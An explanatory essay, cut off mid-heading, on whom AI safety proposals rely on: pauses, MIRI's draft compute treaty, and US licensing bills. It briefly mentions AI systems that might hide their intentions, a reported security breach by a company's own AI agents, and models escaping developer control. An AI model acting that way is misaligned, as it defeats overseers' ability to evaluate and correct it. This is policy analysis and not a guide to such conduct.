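# Whom AI safety proposals trust: pauses, licensing, compute monitoring, single projects and open release

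## What a safety proposal assumes about whom to trust

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm, either because people misuse it or because AI systems act on their own against human interests. Researchers, companies and lawmakers have proposed many ways to lower these risks, and almost all of the proposals would move some decision from one group to another. A licensing law, for example, would require a company to get a regulator's permission before releasing a powerful model. Its supporters doubt that companies will hold back when doing so costs them money, and they count on officials to judge the models competently and honestly. Supporters of open release want developers to publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run and modify a model. They distrust both companies and officials, and instead count on users to do more good than harm with the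 published models and on defenders to keep pace with attackers.

Both camps have to trust somebody. Judging their proposals means asking whether the people each camp relies on will behave as it needs them to, and whether the camp has any reason to expect better of them than of the people it distrusts.

### Trusted and trustworthy

Security engineers can call a person trusted without thinking well of them. Ross Anderson's *What Is Security Engineering?* (2020) uses the US National Security Agency's (NSA) definition, under which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the system's security policy, and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. Anderson's example is an NSA employee selling key material, the secret data that protects coded messages, to a Chinese diplomat in an airport toilet. The employee was trusted because the agency's security depended on him, but he was not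 trustworthy.

Applied to AI policy, the term "trusted actor" means one whose failure or misconduct would defeat a proposal, whether or not it deserves trust. An actor is trustworthy if evidence suggests it will behave as the proposal requires. A trust assumption is a claim about an actor's behaviour that must be true for the proposal to work. A trust asymmetry means suspecting one actor while relying on another that may have similar motives or weaknesses.

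On these definitions, relying on trust is a drawback, and a good design requires little of it. Anderson mentions a bank's rule that two managers must authorise any transaction over $1 million. One crooked manager can no longer rob the bank alone, so the bank depends less on the honesty of each. Checking also reduces the need for trust, but it takes money and effort. *Trust or Check?* (2026), an evolutionary model of how AI users and developers respond to each other, defines trust as reduced monitoring when monitoring is expensive. In the model, formal rules and appeals to trust are not enough to produce safe AI; users must have the means to stay vigilant, and developers must face real consequences for unsafe behaviour. Busuioc and Maggetti, cited in *Conditional Values* (2026), also argue that public trust should follow accountability and demonstrated trustworthiness, and that governments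 should not simply maximise it.

Proposals often leave their trust assumptions unstated. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) examines five American proposals, from a company, civil-society groups, academics, California legislators and US senators, and lists the conditions each needs to succeed. Four of the five depend on a government with enough talent and capacity for technical work such as setting standards. Four also assume that independent auditors exist and have the capacity and access to examine AI systems.

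One of the five, the civil-society proposal "Zero Trust AI Governance", is named after the cybersecurity practice of constantly verifying every user of a network. It applies this principle to AI companies but relies on federal agencies, Congress and outside auditors to do the verifying. Trusting those bodies may be sensible, but the choice needs a defence. The four assumptions about actors that Narayanan and colleagues identify are also limited to ability, whereas a trust assumption covers willingness too, since a regulator with excellent engineers can still use its powers for the wrong ends.

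### Five proposals and the actors they share

The same few actors appear in most debates about AI safety. There are the frontier developers, meaning the companies that train the most capable models. There is one's own government, and there are rival states, which for American writers chiefly means China. Chip makers and inspectors matter because training and running AI takes large amounts of compute, the specialised chips and the calculations done on them. The public comes in several roles at once, as voters, as users and as possible misusers. Five proposals divide suspicion and reliance among these actors in different ways:

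- A pause would stop developers from training more capable models for a time, and its supporters rely on governments to apply the stop to everyone and to lift it when the reason for it has gone.
- Licensing would require official permission for the most powerful models, and its supporters rely on a regulator that stays competent and does not come to serve the firms it regulates.
- Compute monitoring would track AI chips so that nobody has to take a developer's or a rival state's word, and its supporters rely on the people who make, count and inspect the chips.
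- A single project would put the most advanced development under one national or international organisation, and its supporters, who fear a race among several developers, rely on the leaders of the one that remains.
- Open release would give everyone the weights of powerful models, and its supporters, who fear a few companies or governments holding all the power, rely on the public at large.

### Behavioural symmetry

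The complaint that reformers suspect one group and idealise another is much older than AI. It is a founding idea of public choice, the branch of economics that applies assumptions about market behaviour to politics. In March 2023, prominent researchers and executives signed a letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, together with new regulators, audits and tracking of large computing resources. Marginal Revolution's *The permanent pause?* (2023) asked whether the letter showed even a peripheral awareness of public choice. The post cited the US Congress and its debt-ceiling crises as an example of the institution that would have to carry out such proposals.

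The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan make the full argument for the principle in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their book *The Reason of Rules*. Suppose an analyst assumes that people in business are selfish and people in government are public-spirited, and then finds that government does better. The finding is worthless, because nobody can tell how much of it comes from the institution and how much from the assumption. So the analyst should hold human motives constant and change only the rules. If officials then behave better than executives, the rules they work under must explain the difference, and the analyst should be able to identify how. Anyone who claims that people's motives change when they enter public office bears the burden of proof.

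Behavioural symmetry means that an analyst assumes the same motives for the executive and the regulator. This is not cynicism, though it is easily mistaken for it. Munger's 2026 introduction to public choice for Econlib says that motives are mixed in both markets and politics, and that the principle counts equally against thinking government always wicked and thinking it always kind. Economists differ over which motives to assume. Tilley, Brennan and Munger (2025), in *Behavioral symmetry*, describe people as primarily self-interested. Thomas and Thomas (2024), in *Behavioral symmetry with humanomics*, work with fellow feeling and the wish to deserve praise. Either picture is compatible with symmetry.

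Brennan and Buchanan have a separate reason for assuming the worst when writing rules. A woman hiring a builder checks his reputation first and would not hire a man she thought was a crook. Her lawyer still drafts the contract as if he were one, because a contract is there in case things go wrong. By the same reasoning, rules designed for the average official will be too weak. Brennan and Buchanan admit that a rule that stops a bad official from doing damage may also stop a good one from helping. Applied to AI, their argument supports binding developers even if most of them are conscientious, and also binding whoever sets and enforces the rules for developers.

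### The nirvana fallacy

In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticized his profession for judging existing arrangements against an ideal and calling them inefficient when they fell short. He called this the nirvana approach. He wanted economists to compare real arrangements with each other, and to use the ideal only as a yardstick for that comparison. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) reprints the central passage.

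Demsetz was criticizing Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that markets invest badly in invention, partly because private investors avoid risk. Arrow thought the best outcome would require government, or some other body not subject to profit and loss, to pay for research. The US securities regulator Hester Peirce recounts Demsetz's reply in *Alligators in Nirvana*, a 2019 speech. He said that a government might take a more neutral attitude to risk, but that somebody had to demonstrate it, since "government is a group of people". Peirce also retells George Stigler's joke about a judge in a competition between two singers, who hears the first make mistakes and gives the prize to the second without listening to her.

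A writer who shows that AI companies cut corners in a race, and concludes that a regulator should take charge, has examined the companies but not the regulator. Opponents of regulation can make the same mistake in reverse. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, a May 2026 article from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, does this. It quotes Demsetz on firms seeking regulation to escape competition, then praises Anthropic for finding the dangers of its own Mythos model through in-house testing and limiting access to a small coalition of companies, without a government mandate. This compares what regulators typically do with one favorable example of a company's conduct. Relying on developers' restraint would require evidence of how other companies behave, and of how Anthropic behaves at other times.

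An exchange in 2024 came closer to a real comparison of governments and firms. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) argued that governments neglect existential risk because most of the harm would fall outside their borders and after the next election. A commenter asked why anyone should then entrust the risk to firms, which care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered with the example of a retiring farmer, who has no further use for his soil but won't exhaust it because that would lower the price of the farm. This is the kind of answer Brennan and Buchanan demand, since it explains a difference in behaviour by a difference in rules. But it is less useful for AI, because the price of a farm reflects damage to the farm, while a developer's share price reflects damage to strangers only to the extent that courts or customers make the developer pay for it. Tabarrok also concedes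 that firms' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways.

### Who guards the guardians

Anyone who proposes a regulator because they distrust companies faces the question of who will watch the regulator. The Roman poet Juvenal asked the same question about the men whom husbands set to guard their wives. Hurwicz (2007), in his Nobel lecture *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, analyzed the problem using game theory. People subject to rules can make illegal moves as well as legal ones, and enforcement succeeds when the illegal moves are less attractive. Enforcers can also make illegal moves, such as taking bribes. If each guardian needs another guardian, the chain never ends, and enforcement looks impossible.

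Hurwicz thought everyday experience showed otherwise, and he described several ways to end the chain. Some enforcement is physical and needs no honest guard, like the spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. He also thought that a few people, whom he called intervenors, have the integrity to refuse corruption and enough standing to discourage it in others. Voters can be the top level of guardians if the officials who supervise the enforcers are elected. Guards can also watch each other in a circle, where the first watches both the treasure and the third guard, the third watches the second, and the second watches the first.

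Ambition can also motivate officials to enforce the rules. In one of Hurwicz's cases, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials set up a sting operation and had the corrupt members arrested. Those officials did not need to be unusually virtuous, because the arrests advanced their careers. Hurwicz promised no general solution, and he cited Prohibition in the United States as a law that nobody ever enforced effectively. His lecture implies that supporters of an AI proposal should be able to say where its chain of guardians ends and why the guardians at that point would do their job.

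### When an asymmetry is justified

An analyst should start with the same assumptions about an enforcer and those it oversees, but can still conclude that one deserves more trust than the other. A supporter of oversight can justify relying on an enforcer in at least four ways.

The enforcer may have different incentives. Knight First Amendment Institute researchers note that the European Union's AI Act leaves most developers, even of high-risk systems, to assess their own risks, and they quote the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's objection that "firms lack independence". An outsider is better placed to assess a product's risks if they gain nothing from its release. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who checked their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone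 and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers changed the market so that auditors had reason to report accurately. The auditors became more truthful, and the plants then polluted less.

An enforcer may also be easier to remove or correct. Citizens can vote out a government and, where the law allows, sue an agency. Hurwicz puts the electorate at the top of the chain, but voting works as a check only when voters notice the misconduct. Munger points out that a single voter has little reason to study the details of policy, while organised industries have strong reasons to, so elections are a weak check on favours that get little publicity.

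A third justification is that an enforcer's failures do less damage than a developer's. An official who wrongly delays a useful model may do much less harm than a developer who releases a catastrophic one. This argument weakens as the enforcer's power grows. It is much stronger for an inspector who can only publish findings than for the head of a single project who controls the most capable AI in the world.

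Finally, the enforcer may fail independently of the people it watches. But it adds little security if both fail for the same reasons. Anderson observes that cloud computing makes services more reliable on average, but the remaining failures are bigger and correlated. A regulator that relies on a company's own tests, or shares the company's fear of losing a race to a foreign rival, is likely to fail when the company does.

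### A worked example

A simple inequality shows how these considerations combine. Oversight does more good than harm if

p·d·H > q·A + C

On the left, p is the chance that a developer fails dangerously, d is the share of such failures that the enforcer prevents, and H is the harm from one such failure. On the right, q is the chance that the enforcer abuses its power, A is the harm from that abuse, and C is the harm from wrongly delaying safe and useful models.

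In an invented example, p is 0.10, d is 0.5 and H is 100, which makes the left side 5. If q is 0.20, A is 20 and C is 0.5, the right side is 4.5. This enforcer goes wrong twice as often as the developer, but oversight still helps because the enforcer's failures are much less harmful. If A rises to 30, the right side becomes 6.5, and the same enforcer does more harm than good. The two sides are equal when A is 22.5.

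Each justification for an asymmetry changes particular terms. Better incentives lower q and may raise d. Courts and elections lower q, and also lower A if they cut an abuse short. Limited powers lower A. Independence mostly affects d. Suppose the enforcer is laxest when developers are most reckless, so d drops to 0.3. The left side then falls to 3, and oversight with the original A of 20 is no longer worthwhile, even though the enforcer has not become more abusive.

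The inequality also shows why supporters of oversight must assume that the enforcer and the developer differ in how likely they are to fail or how much harm they would do. If they didn't differ, q would equal p and A would equal H. Since d cannot be greater than 1, the left side could never exceed the right, and no enforcer would be worth having.

Policymakers more often choose how much power to give an enforcer than whether to have one. In *The new comparative economics*, Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues (2003) describe that choice as a trade-off between disorder, the harm that private people do to one another, and dictatorship, the harm that the state does to them. They rank four ways of controlling business from least to most state power: market discipline, private lawsuits, regulation and state ownership. The best choice minimizes the two harms combined. If each increase in state power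 prevents less disorder than the one before, a society should stop when the next increase would add as much harm from dictatorship as it prevents from disorder. Djankov and colleagues expect that point to differ between countries, and between industries in the same country.

People who agree about governments can still disagree about oversight, because they disagree about p. In the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI partly because he was disillusioned with where AI regulation was heading, wrote that supporters of regulation know it often misfires but think a world without it is even more likely to end in disaster. Richard Ngo replied that the regulation favoured by people who put the chance of AI catastrophe above 80% has a significant chance of causing a catastrophe itself, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse than companies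 at making AI safe. Kokotajlo answered that the same reasoning would count against surgery on a patient who seems likely to die without it. If Ngo is right, A is about as large as H. With both at 100 and d and C unchanged, someone who puts p at 0.10 should accept an enforcer only if its chance of abuse is below 4.5%, while someone who puts p at 0.80 should accept one with a chance of up to 39.5%.

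## Pausing AI development by agreement or law

Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely may want a pause rather than just inspections of developers. A pause would stop the most advanced development until people know how to do it safely. The case for one doesn't depend on developers being greedy or reckless, because even an executive who is frightened of the technology may build it. A company that stops alone loses its place to a competitor, and the world is no safer. Governments are in the same position with each other. If everyone has to stop at once, those who wanted to stop can do so without losing their place.

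Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) roughly estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. A joint American and Chinese pause that did not bind other countries might gain a couple of years. They therefore want a halt that binds every country.

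The argument initially meets the standard of behavioural symmetry, since it assumes that executives and heads of state respond to competition in the same way. But somebody has to enforce the halt, and the only candidates are the states themselves.

### From an open letter to a draft treaty

The March 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop, but the companies went on training. The institute wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it believed the companies would like a pause themselves but might feel competitive pressure to carry on. Its precedent was recombinant DNA research, in which biologists halted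 some experiments in the 1970s and agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in 1975.

Later proposals relied on governments from the start. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty for all UN members, with an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency to approve large training runs. The treaty would allow models more powerful than GPT-4 only if somebody could guarantee their safety. One of its tests for "more powerful" is whether training took over 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure the size of a training run.

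In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also listed Steve Bannon among the early signatories. By July 2026 the statement had over 71,000 signatures.

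That month, employees of the AI companies published their own letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Senior executives signed it, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development (quoted in Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

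The employees' letter is good evidence that senior people in the industry accept pause supporters' claims about competition, but weaker evidence that they would welcome a halt, because "we can't stop alone" is also a convenient belief for anyone who wants to continue.

### How MIRI's draft agreement would work

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably lead to human extinction. They published a full draft treaty of fifteen articles, with commentary, in November 2025. Its central rules limit the size of training runs:

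| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with code and data, approved techniques only, and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Ban |

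The upper limit is a tenth of PauseAI's, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. One was the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Companies could keep running those models but could not improve them much.

To make the limits enforceable, states would bring every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ in under three hours.

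Limits on chips would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and sixteen unregistered chips could train it in about a week. So the draft also bans research into much better training methods and more efficient AI chips, and each state would need an agency to penalise researchers who break the ban.

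These rules mostly concern training, because in 2025 Scher and colleagues did not think that running existing models could bring superintelligence much closer. They wrote that models able to automate much of AI research would need controls on their use too, which would be more invasive. Many of the employees who signed the July 2026 letter expect such automation soon. If they are right, a treaty would have to go further than the draft does, and inspectors would need to know what people use the models for.

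An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body under it would track chips, monitor training and propose changes to the limits, and either council member could veto its decisions. The head of this body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

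Inspectors would watch the declared sites continuously, in person and with cameras and power measurements, though foreign inspectors might get less access to sites that matter for national security. A government that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, which gives inspectors access within 24 hours. The council would have to approve the request by consensus, and the suspected state would have to accept the individual inspectors. China or the United States could therefore block the inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory.

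Punishment has the same weakness. The council could make a violator give up hardware, or call for sanctions, but only after it had found a violation, and the draft doesn't require an accused member to abstain. That leaves only the draft's last resort for use against the two strongest members. Any party with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement may act alone, with sabotage or air strikes if gentler measures fail or time is short. The other parties promise not to retaliate. This is an alarming way to enforce a rule between two nuclear powers, and it deters cheating only if each believes the other might attack.

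The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the halt, including strong controls on misuse and a years-long record of success in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). But these conditions appear only in the paper's discussion, not in the treaty's articles. Under the articles, the council can amend the agreement by consensus, and the other countries can only make recommendations. A review conference would meet every three years. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. It would still face attack if it then tried to build superintelligence.

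### Relying on the states that want to race

Supporters of the draft distrust every developer and every state's promise not to race. Yet they rely on those same states to catch each other cheating and to refrain from secret military projects. They also rely on governments to use their new powers over researchers and data centres only for the treaty's purpose, and to give those powers back at the end. Scher and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They name covert state projects inside member countries as one of the main ways the agreement could fail, and they say it is hard to predict how well their safeguards would work.

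Supporters usually reply that the treaty does not depend on goodwill. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, compares it to the defensive alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposes a milder treaty under which states would halt risky training only when loss of control was close. It argues that once the most powerful countries had signed, it would be in their interest to check each other's compliance.

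An invented example shows how much fear can do. Suppose a government values winning the race safely at 10 and a catastrophe at −100, and let r be the chance that the superintelligence it builds causes a catastrophe. A secret project that nobody detects is then worth

10(1 − r) − 100r = 10 − 110r

This is negative if r is above about 9%. A government that puts the risk at 10% would not cheat even if there were no inspectors. Inspection matters most for governments that think the risk is low. A government that puts it at 2% values the same project at 7.8. If the penalty for being caught is 20, inspectors would need to catch more than 28% of such projects in time to deter it.

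The calculation also assumes that the rival is keeping its word. Suppose the government that puts the risk at 10% becomes certain that its rival is building superintelligence in secret, and counts losing the race as a loss of 20. If it holds back, it faces a 10% chance of catastrophe anyway and a 90% chance of losing, for an expected value of −28. If it races with an even chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe stays the same, the expected value rises to −14.5, so it would race even though it still feared catastrophe. Scher and colleagues likewise write that leaders may have to weigh the risk of somebody else's covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

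So the reply is right that the states need not like each other, but they do need to agree roughly on how dangerous superintelligence is. Scher and colleagues say that as of mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Each state also needs good evidence that the other has stopped. The draft lets governments keep using satellites and spies, which would help them find large data centres. For smaller sites they would depend more on inspections and whistleblowers, and the suspected state can veto a challenge inspection. Removing that veto would make the treaty more credible but probably harder to sign.

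Mutual fear between the American and Chinese governments gives no protection against abuses that neither minds in the other. Hurwicz imagined guards watching one another in a circle, and here there would be only two guards. China has a strong reason to expose a secret American training run but little reason to object if American officials use the research ban to harass a critic, and the same is true in reverse. Both governments might also like an arrangement that lets them supervise every other country's AI industry.

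Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the agreement for authoritarian ends, but argue that without it a private company will probably build superintelligence, which perhaps one to ten people would control. They are right to compare the agreement with what would happen otherwise rather than with perfect government. But they compare it with one of the worst outcomes of having no agreement, and a country without one could still put other checks on its companies.

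### Could a pause become permanent?

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end. Some past moratoriums ended fairly quickly, including those on recombinant DNA in 1974 and, in 2014, on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. But the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963, and the bans on human cloning show no sign of ending. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy, meant to last three months, became a complete phase-out.

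Barnett expects an AI pause to be extended by default. He doubts that anyone could prove a system safe within decades if the law required it, since the system might hide its intentions. People who fear for their jobs would also want the pause to continue. Computers would keep improving in the meantime, so AI could advance very suddenly once the pause ended. The longer the pause lasted, the more frightening that sudden advance would look.

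Barnett's second objection concerns what it would take to sustain a long pause. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, and a country that broke an AI ban might gain far more than a tax haven does. The price of computation has halved every two to three years, so falling prices would cancel out even an elevenfold increase in the price of chips within about a decade. He concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, though he calls this uncertain.

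The two objections are in tension, because a pause that is very hard to maintain is likely to collapse before it becomes permanent. One commenter on the essay similarly argued that people and states would almost certainly rather give up a pause than accept totalitarianism. Barnett replied that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. This is evidence that such governments are common, but not that a pause would create one in a country that is now free.

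MIRI's draft would need much less surveillance than Barnett fears, at least at first. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to stop. But Barnett argues that human-level AI might eventually take only about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is the draft's upper limit for training runs. If methods improved that much despite the research ban, the training the draft allows could become dangerous, and governments would have to watch many more people.

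Supporters of a pause have three main ways to stop it from lasting forever. One is an expiry date, as in the 2023 letter, which means nobody has to trust an official to end the pause. But the Future of Life Institute admitted that the governance measures it wanted would take longer than six months, and the German example shows that governments can extend a deadline. Scher and colleagues prefer an open-ended agreement because nobody knows how long alignment will take, and leaders can decide later that a shorter halt is enough.

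The second safeguard is to state the conditions for ending a pause in advance. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* proposes this in response to the worry about pausing for too long, and says development should resume when building provably safe AI becomes possible. But PauseAI's treaty proposal says the problem may be unsolvable, in which case nobody should ever train such systems, so PauseAI would accept a permanent ban. Someone must also judge whether the conditions have been met. The Statement on Superintelligence requires "broad scientific consensus" without saying who would decide that it exists, and under a treaty like MIRI's, the experts best placed to judge might be working under the restrictions or for the body that enforces them.

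The third is votes. The Statement's demand for public buy-in suggests some kind of popular consent, and Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, hopes that a body like the United Nations would bring democratic oversight. In MIRI's draft, only the council members' votes count, and one of the two governments does not hold competitive national elections.

Whoever the voters are, the length of the halt depends heavily on what happens when they disagree. Suppose that at each three-yearly review, each of the council's two members has an even chance of wanting the halt to end, independently of the other and of earlier reviews. If both must agree to end it, as in the draft, the chance of it ending at each review is one in four, and the halt lasts 12 years on average. If both must agree to renew it, the average is 4 years. With five members who must all agree, the averages are 96 years and just over 3 years.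 Scher and colleagues expect the council might grow, which would make their halt even harder to end.

A renewal rule would address much of Barnett's worry, but it would also let one government restart the race by withholding its vote. People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone will reasonably accept the risk of a halt that lasts too long, but people who share Barnett's optimism about AI will not, and no voting rule can settle that disagreement. A sensible compromise might let the research ban and the surveillance of researchers lapse unless renewed, while keeping the limit on the largest training runs until the council lifts it. The measures most open to abuse would then be the easiest to end, although the training limit would gradually lose its force if the research ban ended.

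### National and voluntary pauses

A pause need not be a treaty. One country could pass a law, or companies could stop by themselves, and each version relies on different people:

| Kind of pause | Whose behaviour it restrains | Who has to behave well | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global treaty | Developers and states everywhere | The leading governments and the inspectors | A secret state project, or a halt that nobody can end |
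| One-country law | Developers in that country | Its own government, and foreign rivals | A rival catches up |
| Voluntary company pause | The companies that agree to it | Company leaders and their competitors | A company quietly resumes |

PauseAI wants individual countries, above all the United States, to act now, but does not expect any country to hold back for long while others carry on. A national law needs no foreign inspectors, and in a democracy voters or courts can end it without China's consent. Its supporters must still trust their own government not to exempt its military, and trust rivals to follow or at least stay behind. *Pause For Thought* (2023) describes a "surgical" version, in which the leading country waits until just before dangerous AI arrives and pauses only briefly. Waiting would give alignment researchers more advanced systems to study. But someone has to recognise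 the right moment, and Scher and colleagues argue that there is no reliable way to predict when dangerous abilities will appear.

Company pauses can be more or less formal. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which a developer stops certain work whenever a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers are told and stop related work, and all of them resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The loosest version depends on public pressure alone. In a stricter version, the developers agree to pause together. In another, they let a single auditor test their models, so the company that would lose money by stopping doesn't decide whether its own model is dangerous.

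Individual companies sometimes pause training on their own. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach by the company's own AI agents had forced it to pause training. A company can arrange such a pause in a day, without a treaty or outside enforcement. But it can also end the pause whenever it likes, and its competitors can keep training in the meantime.

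## Licensing developers and approving models before release

Licensing would move decisions about training or release from companies to a government, and one country could introduce it without a treaty. The government can license the developer, as it licenses a bank, or approve each model before release, as it approves each new medicine.

The case for licensing developers or approving models before release is that a developer collects the profit from a model, while strangers bear most of the harm if it helps somebody build a biological weapon. Lawsuits only partly correct this. Suppose a company worth $200 billion expects to earn $10 billion from releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, five times the profit. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $2 billion, and its shareholders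 can still expect to gain from the release.

The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the threat of a lawsuit controls a risk poorly when the injurer could not pay for the harm or might escape suit. He also argued that companies often know more about their own risks than a regulator does, which is a reason to leave decisions to them.

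American law already requires permission in other dangerous industries. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner design before airlines can fly it, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it. The law leaves the final decision to an agency that does not profit from approval, even if the company's engineers or scientists are honest and able.

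Supporters of AI licensing also argue that AI companies should no longer set their own rules. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, wrote that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, drew the same lesson from social media, where Congress left companies to regulate themselves. Adam Schiff is a Democratic senator from California, where many AI companies are based.

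### From a 2023 paper to three bills

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems. Two months later Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, set out the idea in detail in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is released, and that its abilities spread quickly to other people. They wanted safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and a regulator with power to enforce the standards, possibly by requiring licences to release models or even to train them.

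Altman later changed his mind. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

Congress did not take up licensing at first. A June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have stopped states from regulating AI model development for three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In July its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of that version, calls it "still a visibility bill at heart", though with an emergency authority. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. That month Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe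 models*, described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block models, and override state AI laws.

By December there were three stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Schiff's MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act drafted by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

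| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| How the government can stop a model | By withholding the approval that every advanced model needs before release | By blocking release, or by emergency order | By blocking a dangerous model |
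| Federal safety standards | A model must win approval | Binding, set by the government | None that bind |
| Status on 4 December 2026 | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor | Revised bill without its former Republican co-sponsor |

The bills differ most in what happens when officials do nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, a model cannot be released without approval, so a slow or understaffed regulator holds back good models as well as bad ones. If the government can only block releases, the same regulator lets both through.

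The proposals also differ in how early the government can step in. Approval before release doesn't help if a model escapes its developer's control during internal use, or helps build a more dangerous successor. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before internal use too. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. As Hashim and colleagues point out, the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. But apart from the emergency orders, most of these measures would not start for 18 months.

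An appeal is the main protection for a company that thinks officials have treated it unfairly. Unless a statute says otherwise, a company can challenge a federal agency's final decision in court, where judges ask whether the decision was arbitrary or capricious. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also promise due process in a November statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Judges are good at spotting when an agency skipped a required step or gave no reasons, but they usually defer to its technical predictions, so a developer would struggle to overturn a finding that its model is too dangerous. A case can also take a year or more, and by then a frontier model is out of date.

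None of the three is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI draft came out on 2 December and Schiff introduced his bill a day later, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one.

### What the companies propose

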